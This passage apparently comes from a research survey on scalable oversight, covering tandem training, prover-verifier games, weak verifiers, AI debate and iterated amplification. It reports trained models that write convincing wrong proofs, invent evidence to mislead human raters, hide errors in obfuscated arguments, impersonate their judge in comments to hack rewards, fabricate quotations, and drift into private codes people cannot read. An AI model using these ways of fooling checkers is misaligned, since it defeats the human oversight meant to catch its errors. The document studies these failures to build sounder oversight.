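The choice of junior also limits the result. In Jiao and colleagues' main experiments, the junior was an earlier version of the senior, with the same vocabulary and habits, so the senior only had to keep a style it already had to stay compatible. A person or another company's model might need the senior to do something it has never done. West and colleagues' senior did have to adopt new habits, but it also came from the same model family as its junior.

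Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Compositional RL* that training with partners can work more widely. They trained a model with 27 billion parameters in a team with three larger, frozen models and rewarded only the team's result. They tested three ways of working together on eight tasks, including programming and science. Their method produced the best team member in 21 of 24 cases and raised team scores by an average of 4.0 to 5.4 points. The gains carried over to new tasks, new ways of working together and different partners. Ordinary training sometimes improved the model's own answers but made the team worse.

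A joint reward includes credit for the partners' work, but Feng and colleagues show that this share cancels out when the algorithm compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose the partners alone would score 0.6 on a question, and four attempts with the trained model score 1, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting 0.6 from each gives contributions of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6, which average 0.15. The first three are 0.25 above this average and the last is 0.75 below it. The original scores differ from their average of 0.75 by the same amounts. The same arithmetic applies to the tandem version of GRPO.

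But the model that Feng and colleagues trained was smaller than its partners. It learned to be useful to stronger models, whereas tandem training teaches the stronger model to adapt to a weaker one. The study supports the general idea of rewarding the joint result, but it provides little evidence about whether, outside mathematics, a strong model can learn to produce work that a weak one can continue.

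No people took part in either tandem experiment, and it is hard to see how a person could replace the junior in training. Jiao and colleagues trained their senior on about 15,000 joint solutions to reach the version they chose (16 problems per step, with eight attempts at each). A person would have had to write about half the words in each solution, one or two at a time. Jiao and colleagues suggest using models that imitate people of a particular skill level, as Maia does in chess, but note that no equally accurate imitations exist for general work with language.

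### If both partners learn

Freezing the junior prevents the two models from developing a private code, though it seems wasteful because both partners can learn in real work. If both models trained on the joint reward, they could start using "green" to mean "multiply by two", for example, and lose nothing as long as both made the change. Their handoffs would become smoother while their text became useless to anyone else. A frozen junior cannot learn the new meaning, so a senior that used the word that way would lose rewards.

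Older experiments show that the worry is realistic. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes work in which simple agents, rewarded only for reaching shared goals, invented a language of abstract symbols. In another experiment, language models that trained together on a game of describing objects shifted the meanings of ordinary words. West and colleagues suggest that anyone who trains both partners should anchor them to human language and run audits to check that they stay anchored.

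A model can also develop a code without a partner. Sullivan and Koller trained copies of one model separately on the same problems and found that each drifted in its own way. Such copies may therefore lose the ability to follow each other. Training them with the same frozen junior might prevent this, though neither tandem experiment tested it.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on a model's drift from human language limits the reward it can earn. If the loss were large, tandem training would have to sacrifice capability to keep the senior close to its partner. But their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. People are never completely certain of an answer, so a model that approached complete certainty would drift without limit by this measure, even if its reasoning stayed in perfect English. The proof also does not show how much a given limit would reduce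 the reward. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment, the senior that stayed closer to the junior scored 0.71 points lower, and the true difference may be zero.

A frozen junior model keeps the senior's writing readable to people only to the extent that the junior reads as people do. Sullivan and Koller cite a method for compressing text into a form that language models can read but people cannot. If the junior can continue from such text, nothing in the joint reward discourages the senior from writing it.

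## Can a weaker checker judge solutions it could not have written?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a weaker partner that can't continue a stronger partner's work may still be able to tell whether the finished work is right. Much of scalable oversight depends on this being true.

A child who could never have solved a sudoku can still check a finished one in a few minutes. The grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and each must contain every digit from 1 to 9. The child checks these 27 groups and compares the grid with the printed clues. Any mistake will show up in one of these checks, so a grid that passes is correct even if the person who filled it in meant to cheat.

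A weaker checker can't reliably judge a long program with a subtle flaw. Suppose one line among the ten thousand in a pension system treats every fourth year as a leap year. The system's dates will be correct until the end of February 2100, so a test with any date from the past hundred years will pass. A reviewer who finds no flaw can't tell whether the program has one, because nobody has a list of everything that could be wrong with a pension system, like the one the rules of sudoku give for a grid.

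*The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the gap between producing and checking to P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. That theory covers only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and it doesn't establish that a long program or a piece of medical advice can be.

A clever test can sometimes make checking quick. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses the example of multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers. To check a claimed product C of A and B, the checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones, works out A(Br), and compares it with Cr. For large matrices, this takes a small fraction of the work of multiplying A by B, and a wrong C passes at most half the time. A wrong product therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such tests. But if a person carries out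 each test correctly 97% of the time, a right product will pass all five only about 86% of the time.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues set two conditions for a judge, completeness and soundness. The 86% chance of accepting a right product corresponds to completeness, and the chance of up to 1 in 32 of accepting a wrong one corresponds to soundness. In its strict form, completeness requires the judge to accept every solution from a helpful system that is always right, and soundness requires it to reject every incorrect solution that a system of the same kind could write.

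A checker can easily accept every correct solution or reject every incorrect one if it doesn't have to do both, because it can just accept everything or reject everything.

Soundness is also much more demanding than a high score on a test. A checker might catch 99 of every 100 mistakes that models ordinarily make, yet catch none from a system that has learned to make only the kind it misses. Kirchner and colleagues accept that no neural network will meet either condition perfectly, so they ask only that the checker accept most of the helpful system's correct solutions and resist a limited set of attacks.

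### The prover-verifier game

Their method, which they developed at OpenAI in 2024 from an earlier game by Anil and colleagues, trains the checker and its opponent against each other. The *prover* writes solutions to school arithmetic problems and the *verifier* scores them. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment training the verifier had taken only a thousandth of the computation. Each round goes like this:

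1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions end in the right answer. It trains on an even mix of right and wrong solutions by the original prover and the provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives an instruction, chosen at random, to be either helpful or sneaky.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards helpful solutions for being correct and convincing the verifier, and sneaky solutions for being incorrect and convincing it.
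4. Both models return to their starting state. Only the new solutions carry over, as training material for the next verifier.

Suppose the verifier gives four solutions to one problem scores of 5, 3, 0 and 0, for an average of 2. The last two are below average, so each earns −1 whether or not it is correct. The first is 3 above average, so if it is correct, it earns 3 for a helpful prover and −3 for a sneaky one. The second is 1 above average, so if it is incorrect, it earns −1 for a helpful prover and 1 for a sneaky one.

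In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. One early attempt rambled about what the word "lemonade" implies. By the third round, the prover could write a tidy solution to a problem about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, where a gallon of paint costs 50 dollars and covers 400 square feet. The only faulty step gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay 100 dollars each instead of 75.

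When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to it. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that they had chosen poor settings for these two cases. Among the sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, none of the researchers' attacks beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation, although each attack had 8,000 training steps.

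### What the theorem promises

Kirchner and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealized version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a way of judging and the provers then respond as well as they can. The game is in *equilibrium* when no player would gain by changing its strategy. In any equilibrium, the helpful prover is always right, the verifier always accepts its solutions, and no sneaky prover can get a wrong answer accepted. Conversely, a prover and verifier with these properties always form part of an equilibrium.

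Real models break several of the proof's assumptions. The idealized provers can follow any rule for turning problems into solutions, so a sneaky prover will find a flaw in the verifier if one exists. A language model can learn only some of these rules, so a flaw may exist even if the model doesn't find it in 8,000 steps. Training also isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Finally, the proof assumes that some available verifier makes no mistakes, which is uncertain when the verifier is weak.

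The rewards depart from the theory as well. The theorem requires any solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than any that doesn't. Under the reward that worked best, a correct solution that scored below average could earn less than a convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, but the helpful and sneaky provers soon developed different styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize these styles instead of judging the mathematics.

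The method also needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on those answers. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained this way would also write checkable solutions to problems that nobody can mark, but they did not test this.

### People with 45 seconds

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements of solutions, with up to 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They were good at judging the original model's solutions. After training for correctness alone, the prover began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover from the game was much better at arithmetic than the original model, and by the last round its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's.

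The evidence about deception is much weaker. The finding that people did worse on the sneaky prover's later solutions comes from a pilot with 10 people, who had a minute for each solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue may explain the decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The human results therefore support completeness better than soundness.

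The experiment is now dated, since current models solve school arithmetic easily. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prover-verifier games have mainly been used to train models, not to check their work in use. One exception is a method in which a fixed, hand-specified verifier questions the trained model about each answer. Other researchers worked on the main drawback that Kirchner and colleagues had found.

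### The legibility tax

The *legibility tax* is the accuracy lost in training for checkability. The prover trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, while one trained only for correctness solved about 80%.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the legibility tax was avoidable, because the prover had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to turn the result into a proof.

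Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built this second model. They trained a *solver* for correctness, then left it unchanged. A *translator* rewrote the solver's solutions in one of two roles. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. The sneaky translator received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

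| System | Accuracy on school arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The solver's and the translator's accuracy differed by only one problem out of 1,024. But the translator could match the solver just by copying its answer, even if the reasoning it wrote above the answer was nonsense, and it did copy the answer 99.8% of the time. The result therefore shows that translation avoids the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether anyone can check the translations.

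The evidence on that question is thin. In the second round, the sneaky translator took longer to find arguments that fooled the verifier, which suggests that the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee also observed that the faithful translations became shorter and better structured, but they did not test the translations on people. The models were also small and old. The solver and translator used Llama-2-7B, and the verifier used Qwen2-1.5B.

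The 22.3% figure is not a fair measure of the original method either. Kim and Lee changed the reward and the training algorithm, gave the sneaky prover the right answer, and stopped after four rounds. Their prover also could not reason before writing its proof, which they say may have been another main cause of the tax.

One of the paper's examples shows how a translation can get worse as it gets shorter. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver worked out that 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translation stated that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 126 today, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation was identical except that it gave the answer as 126. A reader therefore has to do the addition to know which is right. That is easy here, but it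 would not be if the missing step were the hard part of a proof.

### Does the rewritten proof show how the answer was found?

The translator's derivation need not show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee told the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but their training counted a translation as faithful if the final answers matched. The translator could therefore have earned its reward by writing a clean derivation for an answer the solver had guessed or remembered.

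A judge loses nothing by reading only the translation, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. Published mathematics also leaves out most false starts. A watcher would need to read the original reasoning as well, because the translation alone reveals nothing reliable about the solver's intentions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that separating the two texts may even help the watcher, because the solver is not pressured to make its own reasoning look good. The method is less useful to a partner, because the translation exists only once the solver has finished.

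### Training on approval alone

Each of these games uses known answers to keep the prover honest. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version without that protection, in which the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier. Each round ran until fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were right. Later rounds generally took longer because each new verifier had trained on the tricks from earlier rounds.

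The study by Wen and colleagues, published the same year, put people at the end of a similar process, with no retraining of the judge in between. For questions about long stories, they trained one model on a reward that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and another on a reward that imitated general preferences between chatbots. For programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, since people in a pilot study had relied on simple tests. Then 35 freelancers assessed the answers and 10 students assessed the programs, with 250 problems for each task. Among the outputs that were wrong, the share they accepted rose sharply:

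| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The assessors were just as careful with the trained model's programs. They took slightly longer to check them, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong programs now tended to pass every test the assessors wrote, and their code was more tangled, so the faults were harder to find by reading. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

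The main attempt at replication casts doubt on the cause of the original result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o estimated that this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model never saw the story. The trained model could rarely know the right answer, and its reward did not favour finding it, so it could improve only by sounding right.

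Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preferences setting with a newer model, complete stories and room to reason. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned more reward while getting more answers wrong. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model learned little, but the reward hacking did not return, so the original effect seems to have depended on more than the missing text. They did not rerun the other two settings, although they found that the code had also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

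Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information deliberately, because real supervisors can't read everything either. But their paper had not mentioned this and had presented the set-up as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the measurements of how often people accepted wrong answers still stand. But we can no longer conclude that ordinary RLHF would have produced those answers. The experiment is better evidence about a narrower case, in which the model can't do the task and its supervisor can't tell. That case may become more common as people give models harder work.

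### When the writer is stronger than the checker

Stronger models' solutions can be harder to check even when nobody has trained the models to be convincing. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and judged one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

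Many of the checkers solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which gives up the advantage that checking is supposed to have over solving. On hard problems, when a checker rejected a correct solution, its own attempt contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. Models that were better at solving problems were generally also better at judging solutions. On hard mathematics problems, though, accuracy levelled off at around 65% even for the most capable checkers, where guessing would give 50%.

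Results with newer models are more encouraging. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had graded. Each model's score was the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. The weakest, Qwen3.5-35B, scored 76.6%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.7%. The small models erred mainly by accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or filled a gap with their own argument without mentioning the gap.

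One remedy used the second habit. Naik and colleagues told the checker to repair the proof first, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. They combined this instruction with others, such as checking step by step or looking for misused theorems, and accepted a proof only if at least 8 of 12 verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%. The vote was necessary because instructions that were good at finding errors also rejected correct proofs, in some cases more than a third of them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also found that simply pooling verdicts from weak checkers is unreliable. A more careful combination reduced the shortfall caused by failing to pick out a model's correct answers by 14.5% on average.

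A small model can therefore often judge an olympiad proof that it would struggle to write. But the proofs in these tests were not written to fool the checker, so the results provide little evidence about soundness.

Research mathematics is harder to check, even for experts. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. About 30 specialists refereed the 39 resulting proofs, none longer than 12 pages, with two or three referees for each. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof needed no more than minor corrections. But the referees repeatedly found that the systems gave meticulous detail on the routine parts and passed quickly over the hardest steps. Some proofs appealed to "standard arguments" at the crucial point, or cited papers that did not contain the result. In such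 proofs, a weaker checker would have found nearly everything it could follow to be correct, because the gaps were in the steps it could not follow.

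## Can debate or division of labour help a judge decide what it cannot follow whole?

A second AI system as capable as the first might notice gaps in a proof that a weaker checker would miss, and tell the checker where to look. But the two systems would then disagree, and the checker would need a way to decide between them.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using such disagreements for training. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. After training, developers can use the answers without holding a debate each time.

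### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Take the pension system in which one line out of ten thousand treats every fourth year as a leap year. One model, the author, claims that the program gets every date right. Another model, the critic, replies that the program will give 29 February as the date of a payment due on 1 March 2100. The author says this date is correct because 2100 is divisible by four. The critic answers that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The judge looks up the calendar rule and decides for the critic.

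The judge may have read only one line of the program, but it had to understand the disputed step, whether 2100 is a leap year, and why that step settles the larger question. A judge who knew the calendar but couldn't see that the program's dates depend on the leap-year rule would have had no basis for a verdict. The judge also needs a way to confirm that the line is in the program. Irving and colleagues point out that debate works only if the debaters cannot lie about the material they reveal.

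A win for the critic is stronger evidence than a win for the author, because it means the judge has seen a flaw. When the author wins, the judge knows only that this critic found no flaw it could explain, so the judge is relying on the critic's skill and incentive to look. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

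The judge should also not stop as soon as it feels sure. In one of their examples, the first debater proposes Alaska for a vacation and the second proposes Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until the first debater says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt confident after any of these statements. The debate should end only when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

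### What debate could do in theory

A debate can be short even when the full argument is enormous, because the debaters follow only one branch of it. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000. There are 168, but a dishonest debater says 169. Asked for the number in each half, it says 95 up to 500 and 74 above. Its opponent knows the upper half has only 73 and challenges that figure. The dishonest debater then has to split the upper half too, and one of the new figures must again be wrong. After about ten rounds, the dispute is about a single number, such as 871, which the dishonest debater has to call prime. The judge can refute that by dividing 871 by 13, which gives 67.

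In each round, the judge only has to check that the two figures add up to the previous one. The same debate about the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 rounds.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how far this could go. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a powerful model gives it a solution to check, it can settle the questions in NP, which include large sudoku puzzles. If two powerful models debate in front of it, with more rounds for longer questions, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One such question is which player wins a version of Go with a limit on the number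 of turns.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never misjudges the final step. It doesn't show that training would produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption of unlimited computing power so that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the pension system, they would have to document how and why every line works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own computation is short.

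### Flaws that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, the honest debater always knew which half contained the error. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes tests in which the honest debater didn't always know. People served as both debaters and judges, on physics questions among others. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both sides knew that the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

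Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. A quick test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't reliably say which without factoring the number, and splitting the ranges further doesn't help.

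Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, who may realise that the honest debater couldn't be expected to find the factor. They were more worried by the physics questions, such as those about icebergs and a ball on a string, where they saw no reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on many steps.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. A judge who checks one step at random will find it correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for an argument with no false steps. The judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the false one. A judge who can follow every step but has time to check only a few will therefore probably miss the error.

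The judge's own doubts also add up. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of it written. A judge who was 99% sure of each of 30 steps, with independent doubts, would be only 74% sure that all of them were correct.

Random checks work much better when the conclusion doesn't depend on every step. If at least 300 of the 1,000 steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, ten random checks would expose a false conclusion about 97% of the time.

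An honest expert often can't offer the judge a shorter argument. The expert may be confident because of concepts and experience a layperson lacks, and replacing these with simple steps can make the argument far longer than the expert's own reasoning. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many more things than they could establish for a layperson in this way.

### Prover-estimator debate

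Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
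4. The two repeat the process with that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The prover gets a larger reward when the estimator's probabilities are further off, but only if the prover correctly said whether they were too high or too low.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's figure is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, and the estimator doesn't need to find it.

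These rules are harder on an honest prover, because the estimator can also give low probabilities to the parts of a correct argument. The prover is sure to overcome this only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the whole. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of getting the wrong answer, a stable argument satisfies:

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

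A lower ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose an argument claims that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies. If those errors fall at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, a single random error gives each step only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 1,000.

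The prover could instead split the proof in half, then split the halves, and so on. This makes ρ only 2 at each level, but there are about ten levels. An honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. Here that is about 1/2,000, which could be hard to detect during training. The estimator also needs more computation to keep a dishonest prover's reward below such a small value, and the theoretical bound on that computation grows with the square of the precision required.

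Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove versions of completeness and soundness for these rules. An honest prover wins if its argument is stable and it knows the answer to each smaller claim. Even when the argument is unstable, an honest estimator with computation comparable to the prover's can beat a dishonest prover on average. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability, which had affected the main theorem.

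The protocol therefore rejects correct arguments that are too delicate, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This is safer than accepting both, but it doesn't help a judge who needs to know whether a long proof is right. Barnes and Christiano had already suggested that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check.

### Missing information or missing ability?

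Irving and colleagues also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. When two agents argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This judge could recognise digits but saw too few pixels, whereas a person judging a difficult proof may see every line and still not follow it.

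Much of the early evidence from language models also concerns missing information. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not see. The debaters had the text and could quote it in their arguments, and a program checked the quotations. The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, and the judge questions it.

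| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, while making the consultants more persuasive reduced it. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the truth has an advantage in debate. But the advantage may come partly from the quotations, since a debater with the right answer can usually find a passage that supports it.

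In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared both kinds of judge on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. When the debaters had an article that the judges could not see, judges also did better with debate than alone, though judges who could read the article did better still. When judges and debaters had the same information and differed only in ability, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Consultancy is also a weak comparison, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

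*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that handicap by letting the judge see everything. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. In debate, a critic also read the answer and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The last column of the table shows the change from consultancy to debate in the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers.

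| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

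The Gemini result is particularly relevant because the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight without help. Debate improved its judgements even though the judge already had all the information. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but was still statistically significant.

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the other two pairs, and with only five pairs in total, the study can't show which condition matters more. In a sample of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, GPT-OSS-20B, as judge, had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases when only the solver argued. When a critic joined in, this fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

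Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds rarely changed the verdict. A second consultant did not work as well as the critic in the two programming pairs where the researchers tried it. The method therefore seems less like a debate than an *AI critic*, a model that points out flaws for someone else to check. Elasky and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which critics helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, but sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

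Weak judges may find a cooperative format easier. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%. Cooperating models could also agree on a mistake, and then the judge would hear no objection to it.

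The evidence from people is harder to classify. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate at judging claims such as whether an aircraft accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. They mostly lacked facts rather than the ability to follow an argument, though they had no source text to check the debaters against. Consultancy did not improve accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and finished only a little above 50%.

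Combining several people's verdicts, and giving more weight to the more confident, produced a higher final accuracy of 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. The weakest model judges did worst. When the researchers planted no beliefs, all three small models became less accurate after reading debates, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

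### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method on competition mathematics. They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and did not have the right answers. It voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

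When the researchers trained a solver without a critic, its rewards rose while its answers got worse. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the solver trained on the correct answers. Debate reached 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap between those two. It also largely prevented the later decline, which may matter more, since developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

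The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

The judge in these tests could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, so it could often work out the answer instead of relying on the argument. The researchers therefore also tried a handicapped judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to answer in under 50 words. Against this judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge. A weak judge may therefore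 benefit from longer debates, although a single critique was enough for the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested.

Another result counts against the hope that truth is easier to defend than falsehood. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train one critic to classify solutions and another to convince the judge of the true verdict. The first learned to classify accurately, but the second improved only slowly, so knowing which side was right did not make it easy to persuade a weaker judge.

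### Dividing up the question

In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a large question by dividing it into parts. Barnes described the method in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on a larger problem, gives parts of it to that model and combines the results. A new model learns to imitate this whole team, and repeating the process produces models that imitate ever larger teams. If each member divides a question into ten parts, a model that imitates three levels stands in for 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 people.

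In amplification, the person has to understand how to divide a question and how the answers fit together, but not the work behind each answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that amplification resembles debate, which also works down to a claim a person can easily verify. But debate examines only the branch in dispute, while amplification combines the answers from every branch.

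Barnes and Christiano think that obfuscated arguments may also limit amplification. Suppose a team divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into a million ranges and asks whether each range contains a factor. "No" would be a reasonable answer for almost every range, but a million such answers together falsely imply that the number is prime. Other errors arise from how the parts fit together. One piece of a pension program might store amounts in pounds while another reads them as pence, and a reviewer who checks only one of the pieces could find nothing wrong with it.

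*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, an ICLR 2026 paper, divides the judging by expertise. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still know that the problem is not heart disease. Experts in different fields can each rule out answers this way, and researchers can use their statements to estimate a model's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers.

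Suppose each question has five options, and an expert rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. A model that answers wrongly will pick the ruled-out option a quarter of the time. If this happens on 10% of all questions, the model is wrong on about 40% of them, so its accuracy is about 60%. This estimate would need about six times as many questions to be as precise as one based on the right answers.

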